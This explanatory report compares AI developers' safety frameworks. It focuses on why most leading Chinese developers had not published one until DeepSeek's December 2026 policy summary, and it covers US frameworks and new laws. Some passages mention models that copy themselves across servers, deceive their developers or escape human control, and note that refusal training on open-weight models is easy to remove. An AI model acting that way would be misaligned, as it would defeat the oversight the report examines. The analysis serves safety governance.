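# Why some leading Chinese AI developers have not published responsible scaling policies

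## What is a responsible scaling policy?

A responsible scaling policy is a document in which an AI developer says which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Most leading US developers publish one. The leading Chinese developers build some of the world's most capable models, and several have signed public safety promises, but none published such a policy until 3 December 2026. On that day, DeepSeek put a summary of its policy on its website, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026).

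A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy that links dangerous abilities of its models to tests, protections and release decisions. "Responsible scaling policy" is strictly the name used by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. OpenAI calls its document a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, and other companies use other titles. These policies cover frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of ability in the world at the time.

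### How a safety framework works

How a developer responds when its newest model begins to give real help with cyberattacks depends largely on earlier work, in which it identified the severe harms it worried about. METR, a US research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The most common harms it lists are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Some developers also include the risk of models that copy themselves across servers or deceive the people who built them. For each harm, the developer works out a threat model, which is a plausible path from the AI system to the catastrophe. For example, a criminal gang with ordinary skills might use the model to find a flaw in a power company's software, write code that exploits the flaw, and steer that code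 through the company's network.

The developer then picks a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which it must strengthen its protections or halt. OpenAI's April 2025 framework used two. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" when it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. A gang can already hire a skilled hacker, so a model that did the same job for almost nothing would plausibly count as High.

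The wording of a threshold affects which models cross it. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI measured a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, so a new model can cross the threshold even if the previous year's models gave the same help. Microsoft preferred qualitative grades from low to critical, arguing that understanding of these risks is still at an early stage. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, relied more on numerical scores from standard tests.

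Once the model exists, the developer runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether it can help with severe harm or escape human control. Here the developer might build a mock company network and count how often the model breaks in, how far it gets and how much human help it needs. A model that refuses to attack the network may still be able to do so, so testers try to draw out everything it can do, for instance by using a version without refusal training, supplying hacking tools and allowing many attempts. Most frameworks also set when the tests happen, typically during training, before release and after release.

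If the model gets deep into the mock network and crosses the threshold, the developer must match its safeguards to the result. Some safeguards limit misuse, such as training the model to refuse, filtering out requests for attack code, checking accounts more closely, or giving access only to vetted security firms. Others protect the model from theft, because a thief who copied it could run it without the filters. OpenAI had to have safeguards against misuse working before it released a model at its High level. For a model at its Critical level, it also needed safeguards during development, even if it did not plan to release the model.

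Someone has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, reviewed five frameworks to find out who makes that decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, the company's leaders could accept or reject it, and a board committee could reverse their decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided, and the decision then went to the board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Outsiders could not tell from Meta's or xAI's framework who would stop a release. Meta referred to a leadership team without identifying it. xAI did not explain how it made deployment decisions, and it left itself room to argue that a model's benefits may outweigh the risks found in testing.

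As the last step, OpenAI promised to publish summaries of its test results, safeguards and reasons for release for models at High or above, with details removed to protect security and trade secrets. GPT-5 went through the whole process in 2025. According to the Institute, OpenAI compiled internal and external test results into one report, from which the advisory group concluded that GPT-5-Thinking had reached High. Staff then described the safeguards in another report, and outside red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, tested those safeguards. The Institute also found that OpenAI lacked a written duty to tell any outside body when a model exceeded the level of risk it considered unacceptable.

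### Origin and common elements

METR introduced the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on 19 September of that year. Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that perhaps the most notable part of its policy was a commitment to pause scaling its models, or delay deploying them, whenever their abilities outran its safety procedures. It later weakened this commitment. "Scaling" here means making models more capable, largely by training them with more computing power. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter procedures at each higher level. The first version had four levels, according to AISafety.info.

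A week later, METR set out the concept in general terms in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It said a developer should specify how capable a model it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be "too dangerous to continue deploying AI systems" or to scale them up until those protections improve. METR thought wide adoption of good policies would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe compared with business as usual. It did not expect voluntary commitments to be sufficient, and presented the policies as a first step that worried companies could take on their own.

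By December 2025 METR had counted twelve published frameworks, none from a Chinese developer. It found nine common elements, and six frameworks had all nine: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi.

| Element | What the developer sets out | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that would pose severe risk and call for new protections | 9 |
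| Model weight security | How it will keep outsiders from stealing the model | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | How it will keep users from misusing dangerous abilities | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will hold back a model for lack of protections | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building the model | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | How it will avoid underestimating the model in tests | 7 |
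| Timing and frequency of evaluations | When and how often it will test | 9 |
| Accountability | Who, inside and outside, checks that it keeps to the policy | 12 |
| Updates | How it will revise the policy | 12 |

Capability thresholds are arguably the most important part of a responsible scaling policy, but three of the twelve documents lack them, those of Naver in South Korea, Cohere in Canada and the US chipmaker NVIDIA. Cohere's document focuses on malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and illegal discrimination. METR counts all three anyway, so anyone who applies a stricter definition to a Chinese document should also apply it to the Western list, which would then be shorter. Full capability elicitation is the rarest element, which is a problem because a reassuring test result is worth little if the testers did not try hard to draw out the model's capabilities.

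METR (2025) wrote an example framework, with placeholder sections for a company to fill in, and released it into the public domain. A lack of examples to copy is therefore unlikely to explain why a developer has no framework.

### Documents that look like safety frameworks

Arguments about whether a company "has a policy" often go wrong because the two sides have different documents in mind.

A system card is released with one model and reports that model's tests and safeguards, whereas a framework commits the developer to a procedure for later models too. A card may also omit safety information. When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, *The problem with DeepSeek*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, noted that the model's system card did not mention safety evaluations before release. The article acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run such tests without publishing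 the results, but outsiders could not tell.

Ethics statements are even looser. In *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, DeepSeek says it wants to promote "technological inclusivity through openness, transparency, and security". This statement expresses some of the company's values but sets no threshold, so no test result could show that DeepSeek had violated it.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law enforces, usually one that many companies sign together. It may well include a promise to write a framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies committed themselves to test for severe risks and guard against them, yet METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found that only three of them had published detailed policies beforehand. China has a parallel case. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western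 Companies on AI Promises*, describes how DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a set of AI Safety Commitments in December 2024, in which they promised to probe their models for severe threats and to be open about their abilities and limits. DeepSeek's own policy summary appeared two years after that signature. (A framework may itself start out as voluntary and then become a legal duty, as it has for large developers under California's Senate Bill 53.)

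China also requires certain generative AI services to register and complete a security assessment before they open to the public. This filing tells a regulator about the service, and the public sees little of its content, whereas a safety framework tells the public how the developer will handle dangerous abilities. According to an item on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange and a weak source on this subject, approvals appear in periodic public lists and refusals come with minimal explanation.

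A company can also have rules that it does not publish. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no public framework from Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba. In the same comparison, it recorded that Z.ai had a formal written policy of alerting a competent authority, and no one else, if safety tests showed that a model exceeded its "unacceptable-risk" threshold. It also recorded 20 to 30 technical staff on Z.ai's safety teams. So at that date Z.ai had a policy but had not published a framework. Outsiders had little information for judging how good the policy was.

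### Open-weight models

The imaginary cyber model stayed on its developer's own computers, but many leading Chinese models are open-weight. Their developers publish the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that the model uses to process information and produce answers. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model outside the developer's control. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), an article in a Brazilian business magazine, contrasts this with using a chatbot on a website, where the company runs the system and keeps control over how people use it.

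Filters, monitoring and account bans run on the developer's servers, so they do not protect a model that users download and run elsewhere. Refusal training does carry over because it changes the model's weights, but a user with modest skills can train the refusals away. Transformer calls such guardrails trivial to remove.

Releasing a model's weights also cannot be undone. If the developer of a closed model finds that gangs are using it to break into power companies, it can tighten the filters, cut off the accounts or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can delete the file from its own page, but copies already downloaded will still work. Transformer gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. People discovered only after its release that it could produce child sexual abuse material. It is no longer officially available but still circulates widely.

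A framework for open-weight models therefore has to rely heavily on testing before release, and the tests have to reflect what anyone who downloads the weights could do with them. DeepSeek has accepted this in its summary, at least on paper. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company will test candidates for open release without the safeguards of its online service. Eleven of METR's twelve frameworks include security against theft, but this serves little purpose once a developer releases the weights.

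There are also serious reasons to publish weights. DeepSeek argues, according to Yicai Global, that doing so promotes research and innovation, makes models more transparent and strengthens society's defences. Developers outside China publish weights too. Meta said in its own framework that it was dedicated to open release, though its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that the company would be "careful about what we choose to open source".

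### The main Chinese developers

Nine companies matter most for the comparison with the United States. Some are start-ups that do little except build models, and others are large internet groups with many businesses besides AI.

- DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, describes itself as a research team exploring artificial general intelligence. It was little known until January 2025, when it released an open-weight model that ranked among the best in the world.
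- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models, which Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, an article on a Bulgarian news site, places among the most downloaded open-weight families anywhere.
- Moonshot AI is a Beijing start-up with backing from Alibaba. Its models carry the name Kimi.
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the GLM models. According to Singer, it was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments at the 2024 summit.
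- MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, launched its flagship M4 model in December 2026.
- Tencent owns the messaging service WeChat and develops the Hunyuan models.
- ByteDance, the company that created TikTok, runs the chatbot Doubao and makes the Seedance video generators.
- Baidu operates China's best-known search engine and makes the Ernie models.
- StepFun is a Shanghai start-up, founded by a former Microsoft executive, that builds the Step models.

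## Which developers have published one, in China and elsewhere?

By early December 2026, at least thirteen AI developers had published a safety framework, and DeepSeek was the only Chinese company among them. METR counted the other twelve in December 2025, and nine of those were from the United States.

The table lists these thirteen alongside the main developers without a framework. Most of its dates come from the March and December 2025 versions of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of what companies have published. For a company with a framework, the date is when the framework first appeared, as closely as these lists allow. For a company without one, it is the date of METR's check in December 2025. "None found" means that METR had found no framework by then and press reports on Chinese developers' safety measures in late 2026 mention none. A company could still have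 posted one on its Chinese-language website without METR or the press noticing.

| Developer | Country | Safety framework | Date | Signed the Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | Yes, in summary | 3 December 2026 | No |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | None found, but sources conflict | December 2025 | Yes, at the summit |
| MiniMax | China | None found | December 2025 | Yes, later |
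| 01.AI | China | None found | December 2025 | Yes, later |
| Alibaba | China | None found | December 2025 | No |
| Moonshot AI, Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu, StepFun | China | None found | December 2025 | No |
| Anthropic | US | Yes | September 2023 | Yes |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind | US | Yes | By May 2024 | Yes |
| Amazon, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | US | Yes | By March 2025 | Yes |
| NVIDIA | US | Yes | Between March and December 2025 | Yes |
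| Cohere | Canada | Yes | By March 2025 | Yes |
| Naver | South Korea | Yes | By March 2025 | Yes |
| G42 | UAE | Yes | By March 2025 | Yes |
| Mistral AI | France | None | December 2025 | Yes |
| Technology Innovation Institute | UAE | None | December 2025 | Yes |
| Inflection AI | US | None | December 2025 | Yes |
| IBM | US | Only a summary of its existing AI governance | December 2025 | Yes |
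| Samsung | South Korea | Only for AI that runs on its devices | December 2025 | Yes |

Sources disagree about Z.ai. In December 2025, METR listed it among the companies that had promised a framework but not published one. A month earlier, the Future of Life Institute had compared how well companies kept the Seoul commitments, and it recorded Z.ai's framework as published and still being implemented. Yet in the same review, the institute looked for a public framework from Z.ai and found none. Some entries in the comparison rely on companies' survey answers, so Z.ai may have been describing an internal document. "None found" is the safer entry until the text is located.

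Some Chinese documents come close to a framework but, like system cards, cover only a single release. Alibaba said in November 2026 that it had filtered data on offensive hacking out of Qwen4-Max's training data, according to ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (2026). Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* describes precautions that Tencent, Moonshot and Z.ai took with one model each. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published a full risk management framework in 2025, but it is a research laboratory and not one of the nine leading developers.

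A "yes" in the table can also refer to a policy that has changed a good deal over time. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in 2026, five of them from 2026. Readers need the latest version to know what Anthropic promises today, and the earlier ones as well to check whether it has kept its promises.

### The Seoul commitments

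The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the closest thing to a common promise to publish such policies. The British government announced them at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024) lists China's Zhipu, France's Mistral and US companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta among the sixteen signatories.

The signatories agreed to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly, and to show how they had done so by "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next AI summit (ETO AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). They also committed to internal and external red-teaming. A company may change its approach as the science develops, but it must explain the change in a public update. The next summit took place in Paris in February 2025, so the original signatories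 had about nine months to write their frameworks.

Four more companies joined after the Seoul summit, two of them Chinese (MiniMax and 01.AI, a Beijing start-up). DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed by November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. Moonshot, Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and StepFun do not appear among the signatories either. Most leading Chinese developers therefore never promised to publish a framework by the Paris summit.

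Many of the companies that promised to publish a framework did not do so. METR's list of March 2025, a few weeks after the deadline, implies that eleven of the twenty signatories had published one, including one that was only a draft. NVIDIA published its framework later that year, bringing the total to twelve. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also counted twelve companies. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) called compliance "patchy" worldwide and noted that none of the Chinese signatories had kept the promise.

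By December 2025, nine of the eleven US signatories had published a policy, and none of the three Chinese signatories had. Of the six signatories from other countries, Cohere, Naver and G42 had published one, while Mistral, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute had not (Samsung's framework covers only AI on its own devices). The United Arab Emirates and South Korea each had one company that had published and one that had not.

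Mistral is a useful comparison because it resembles the Chinese developers in some ways. It builds general-purpose models, releases many of them with open weights and competes with much larger US companies. It also signed at Seoul and missed the deadline, although France, where it is based, hosted one of the summits. If the Chinese gap is due only to factors specific to China, Mistral's missed deadline must be a coincidence.

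Three Chinese signatories are also too few to prove much. If each company outside the United States had an even chance of keeping the promise, judging by the other six, all three would miss it about one time in eight, which is unusual but not remarkable. The large Chinese developers that never signed are stronger evidence of a difference, since all twelve companies that METR lists as having published a policy were Seoul signatories.

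Companies that signed at Seoul did not necessarily publish policies because they had signed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their policies before the summit, so they were promising to do what they had already done. DeepSeek did not sign at Seoul, and AI Frontiers noted its absence when Chinese companies renewed a similar set of domestic promises in 2025. DeepSeek still published a policy before any of the Chinese companies that had promised one.

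### What DeepSeek's policy contains

DeepSeek posted its document in the "transparency centre" on its website under a title that translates as "Summary of the DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy". According to IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, the document defines systemic risks as those that arise from high-impact dual-use abilities, meaning abilities with both useful and harmful uses. One example is writing code that finds flaws in software, an ability that both defenders and attackers want. DeepSeek says it will identify, measure and reduce these risks throughout a model's life.

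DeepSeek's policy covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. These are much the same as the risks in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but differ somewhat from the usual American list. DeepSeek does not list automated AI research separately, though it might consider that under loss of control. It does include manipulation, which METR found in only two of the twelve frameworks, those of Google DeepMind and NVIDIA. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework and left it to the company's other rules (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

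For each area DeepSeek places an unreleased model in one of three tiers by comparing it with models that other developers have already built. Exame stresses that the comparison runs area by area, so a model's place in general rankings does not settle the matter. A model that is mediocre at most tasks but excellent at hacking would land in a high tier for cyberattacks. The requirements then rise with the tier:

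| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Before any release | Before releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment | Nothing further |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the world's frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, explicit approval | A test without guardrails, and consideration of a staged release |
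| L3 | At or above the world's frontier | Red-line analysis | Proof of a sufficient safety margin, with a written internal record |

DeepSeek's red line is the level of risk it considers unacceptable. In a red-line analysis, the company estimates how much risk would remain after its safeguards and compares that with the red line. The difference between the two is the safety margin. DeepSeek keeps an L3 model's weights private unless the analysis shows enough margin. If it does not, the company can delay the release, replace the model with another version or restrict some of its abilities, according to the business site Inc. Russia.

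Suppose a new DeepSeek model matches the best in the world at breaking into computer networks. DeepSeek might decide that its online safeguards make the model safe enough to offer on its website. Under the policy, it would still need separate approval to publish the weights, and it would have to test the model without those safeguards. DeepSeek could therefore offer the model online indefinitely without publishing the weights.

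This separation is probably the most useful part of the policy. Most US frameworks come from companies that keep their best models closed, so they have little need for it. The policy fits DeepSeek's written view that the question is rarely whether to release a model, and more often through which channel and on what conditions. It sets conditions for withholding weights, but the press accounts mention no conditions for stopping a model's development, which eight of METR's twelve frameworks include. The accounts also don't mention protecting weights from theft, which matters most for an L3 model that DeepSeek has decided not to publish.

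DeepSeek's policy will be overseen by an AI Technology Ethics Committee, a type of body provided for in Chinese rules on technology ethics. The committee must approve the release of weights for any model in L2 or L3, and may invite outside experts when it sees a need. Yicai Global reports that it needs at least seven members, including a chairperson and two vice chairpersons, drawn from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. People whose work benefits from a release will therefore vote on it alongside those responsible for security. Executives at US developers have a similar conflict of interest, though at Anthropic and OpenAI the board also has a role. The accounts of DeepSeek's policy mention no role for a board.

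### Relative and fixed thresholds

DeepSeek's tiers depend on what other developers have released, so a model can change tier while nothing about the model itself changes.

Suppose DeepSeek measures hacking ability by counting how many of 100 mock networks a model can break into. Its new model breaks into 70, while the strongest open-weight model breaks into 60 and the best closed model 85, so DeepSeek's model is in L2. It needs a red-line analysis, strict safeguards and the committee's approval, and DeepSeek has to test it without guardrails before releasing the weights. During this work, a rival publishes the weights of a model that breaks into 75 networks. DeepSeek's model is now weaker than the strongest open-weight model, so it drops to L1 and DeepSeek can release it after an ordinary safety assessment.

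A fixed threshold would give a different result. Suppose another developer's framework requires strong protections for any model that breaks into 65 networks or more:

| | Before the rival's release | After it |
|---|---|---|
| New model | 70 | 70 |
| Strongest open-weight model | 60 | 75 |
| Best closed model | 85 | 85 |
| DeepSeek's tier | L2 | L1 |
| Fixed threshold of 65 | Crossed | Crossed |

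The case for DeepSeek's approach is that a release matters mainly for what it adds to the models already available. If criminals can already download a model that breaks into 75 mock networks, withholding one that breaks into 70 protects very few people and deprives researchers and businesses of a useful tool. Relative tiers are also easier to apply. Nobody knows exactly how many mock networks a model has to break into before it could help cause a catastrophe, but comparing two models on the same test is fairly simple.

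However, a test score may miss much of what a new model adds. The weaker model might be cheaper to run, work on a laptop, or succeed at attacks that the stronger one fails at. A rival's model could also turn out to be more dangerous than its developer thought, and by then DeepSeek might have released several models of its own based on the comparison.

A larger problem arises if many developers use the same rule. One company approves a model slightly stronger than anything available for download, which raises the baseline for everyone. A second company can then publish models just below that level with light checks, and may approve one slightly above it. Each step adds little to what people can already download, but after ten steps anyone can download a model that none of the companies would have released at the start. The baseline moves almost entirely upward, because nobody can recall published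 weights and the strongest models keep improving.

DeepSeek's red lines are supposed to prevent this. They concern the risk itself and, at least in principle, do not change when a rival publishes a new model. The relative tiers determine how closely the company examines a model, and the red lines determine whether a closely examined model is acceptable. But as the press describes the policy, only L2 and L3 models need a red-line analysis, so when the imaginary model drops to L1, it loses the one check that did not depend on rivals.

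The red lines may also be rather vague. According to Actualno, DeepSeek says that they rest mainly on the judgement of frontier safety experts and on an international discussion that is only beginning. That describes the field fairly, and Microsoft gives a similar reason for its own qualitative grades. But outsiders still cannot tell which test result would put a model across a red line.

Most US frameworks use some version of a fixed threshold. In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR compared, the threshold is whether a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons of mass destruction. Google DeepMind measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI, and OpenAI similarly uses the tools of 2021 for comparison. A rival's release in 2026 doesn't change any of these baselines. A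 company may therefore have to withhold or restrict a model even when people can easily get the same help elsewhere, which makes it tempting to rewrite the threshold.

Developers in China and the United States overlap here too, because some in both countries use relative standards, which judge a model partly by what other models already make possible. Meta's framework sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and a model does not uniquely enable something that a rival's published model already allows. Moonshot said in October 2026 that it aimed not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported. Despite the word "absolute", this standard is relative, and it is more permissive than DeepSeek's because it applies only to a model that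 would move the frontier. Meta, Moonshot and DeepSeek have all published the weights of leading models, which gives them a reason to consider what another downloadable model would add to those already available.

Relative tiers work best for a company that is behind its competitors. While DeepSeek trails the best closed models, the three tiers separate its ordinary models from its riskier ones. If DeepSeek took the lead in some area, each new model that extended its lead would be in L3, whether it was slightly better than other companies' models or far more dangerous. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, has a higher level for models that create a new kind of threat.

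### What the summary leaves unknown

DeepSeek published a summary, so the full policy may include some details missing from the press accounts. The most basic missing details are which tests DeepSeek will use, what score counts as matching another model, and whether it compares models when it finishes training one or on the day of release. In the example above, the timing of the comparison determines whether the model needs a red-line analysis.

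Comparing a model with the frontier is also difficult. DeepSeek can download a rival's open-weight model and test it without filters, but it can reach a closed model only through the developer's own service, where the model may refuse to carry out attacks. Such a test would make the frontier look less capable than it is and push some of DeepSeek's models into L3 when they belong in L2, though this error is on the cautious side. DeepSeek can't test a few models at all. Ding and Anderson note that Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organizations, so DeepSeek would presumably have to rely on Anthropic's published results for it.

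The accounts mention no requirement that anyone outside DeepSeek check its work. The committee decides whether to invite outside experts. The written record for an L3 model is internal, and the accounts mention no promise to publish test results, announce a model's tier or report serious findings to a regulator. OpenAI, by contrast, promises in its framework to publish summaries of its tests for models at High or above. The public would mostly see only whether DeepSeek released or withheld a model, which would not show whether its process was excellent or poor.

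As of early December 2026, there was no record yet of DeepSeek complying with its policy, which it had published only days before. It had not announced that it would keep any particular model closed because of the policy. Its next major open-weight release will give outsiders some evidence, because they can download the model and compare it with the strongest open-weight rivals on the same tests. If it matches or beats them at hacking, for instance, DeepSeek should have classified it as at least L2, and anyone could then ask the company for the red-line analysis and the committee's decision.

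## Why did US developers publish safety frameworks?

US developers published their first safety frameworks before any law required them to. Most of the leading companies had one by March 2025, and California enacted the first US law requiring them in September 2025. The companies therefore had other reasons to publish the early frameworks, and the absence of Chinese frameworks is puzzling only if those reasons also applied in China.

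The companies have publicly stated some of these causes themselves. Others deserve less weight because they are outsiders' guesses about who stood to gain.

### Concern about catastrophic risk

The first three companies to publish frameworks were OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their leaders were openly worried about their own technology. All three chief executives signed a one-sentence statement, released in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The idea of a responsible scaling policy came from a small group of people who shared this worry, many of whom had worked at OpenAI. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, and Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had also worked there.

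Worry about AI's risks explains the first few frameworks better than the later ones. xAI, for example, has a framework, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team or was doing any continuing work on the most serious risks.

Concern about losing control of AI also reached China. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s and notes that senior figures from China's AI community joined the 2023 extinction statement. But the Chinese signatories were mostly academics. They can write papers and advise ministers, but they cannot order a company to adopt and publish a safety policy, as a chief executive can.

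By December 2026, at least one Chinese developer had expressed the same concern. DeepSeek opens its policy by saying that a growing body of research points to possible systemic consequences from frontier models, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*. DeepSeek is not known to have given any other motive for writing the policy, though a company would be unlikely to disclose a less flattering one.

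### Pressure from governments and campaigners

In the autumn of 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, including their policies on "responsible capability scaling", before its summit at Bletchley Park. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI responded. All were US companies or parts of US companies, and the White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from the same group that July.

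The Seoul commitments of 2024 then added a deadline for publishing, the Paris summit of February 2025. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published frameworks that month, and xAI published a draft. This is the clearest sign that outside pressure worked, since it is hard to explain otherwise why four competitors published within weeks of each other.

Chinese companies felt much less of this pressure. Alibaba and Tencent sent people to Bletchley, and Carnegie Endowment credits senior Chinese figures' attendance at such events with helping make AI safety a legitimate policy priority in China, though one that ranked below economic growth. But the White House did not ask Chinese companies for commitments, and Z.ai was the only one to sign at Seoul itself. The Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai still had no published framework in June 2026, despite having signed.

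Campaigners also apply pressure by grading companies in public. The Institute surveyed nine developers for its 2026 index. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai replied. The American company xAI did not, nor did DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

### Reputation and the wish to shape regulation

Safety documents may also help a company sell its models and raise money. Sarah Sun, who directs the AI Governance Exchange, a nonprofit in Singapore, told Digitimes that OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish risk assessments to support fundraising and transparency. She is inferring this from outside the companies, but it is plausible. A bank that wants to offer its customers a model has to satisfy its own compliance department, which can review a published policy.

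The same motive may discourage Chinese companies from publishing. Experts cited in the same article say that Beijing's wariness of AI risks leads Chinese companies to be discreet, because they do not want to erode the market's confidence. Publishing a risk report helps a company if investors treat it as evidence of good management, but the company is better off keeping quiet if they treat it as a warning that the regulator may soon take an interest.

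Some public evidence suggests that US developers wanted to shape regulation. In prepared remarks at Bletchley, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described responsible scaling policies as a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed California's Senate Bill 53, which largely wrote into law what Anthropic and its main rivals were already doing. A company that publishes a framework early has a good chance of being regulated under a law based on its own practices.

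The wish to forestall regulation is harder to document, because companies rarely say they adopted a voluntary policy to avoid a law. There is some circumstantial evidence. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Future of Life Institute also finds that reassuring public statements from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI do not match their companies' positions on legislation. But a company can oppose one bill and still want a different one, so this evidence does not show whether the companies wanted to prevent regulation or improve it.

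Chinese developers had less to gain on either count. They have little influence over lawmakers in Sacramento or Brussels, and a document written to impress those lawmakers would not obviously help them with Chinese regulators, who had chosen other policy tools.

### From choice to duty

Lawmakers have since made these voluntary frameworks part of the law. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, notes that new legislation increasingly uses such frameworks to hold companies accountable and includes them in reporting requirements. The three most important laws are California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature amended in 2026 to bring it close to SB 53; and the European Union's AI Act, which is accompanied by a Code of Practice that tells developers of general-purpose models how to comply.

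| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a framework | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if their revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year | The same compute and revenue thresholds | Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations; no revenue threshold |
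| What they must write | A framework covering thresholds, safeguards, security of the weights, governance and internal use | A similar framework | Under the Code, a Safety and Security Framework, and a report on each model |
| What must be public | The framework, and a report with each new frontier model; companies may redact secrets | Much the same | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce the risk |
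| From when | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026; models already on the market have until August 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

An "operation" is a single calculation made while training the model, such as one multiplication. Lawmakers use the total number of operations as a rough measure of ability, since models trained with more computing power have tended to be more capable. The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

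California's law concerns catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Companies still choose their own thresholds and safeguards. But breaking a framework was once only embarrassing, and now a large developer can be fined for breaking its own. This makes the frameworks more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, for example by writing "we will consider delaying release" instead of "we will delay release".

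Europe's system relies more on private reporting. Developers send the full framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission's DG CNECT department that supervises these models, and the public may see only a summary. According to DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the framework must state who in the company oversees the risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance that the process works. The Future of Life Institute adds that signatories to the Code must keep their records for at least ten years and explain every change to the framework in a changelog.

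Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties are mandatory, so a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it assesses and reduces systemic risks.

These laws help explain why US companies still publish frameworks, though they came too late to explain why the companies started. As the American and European deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute. Meta did so despite declining to sign the Code. The Institute criticizes the new versions for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

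In 2024, American companies that published frameworks did so by choice. Since January 2026, large American developers above the thresholds have had to publish one. Comparing how many American and Chinese companies have frameworks therefore reveals less about how much each company cares about safety than it did in 2024.

### Whether the laws reach Chinese developers

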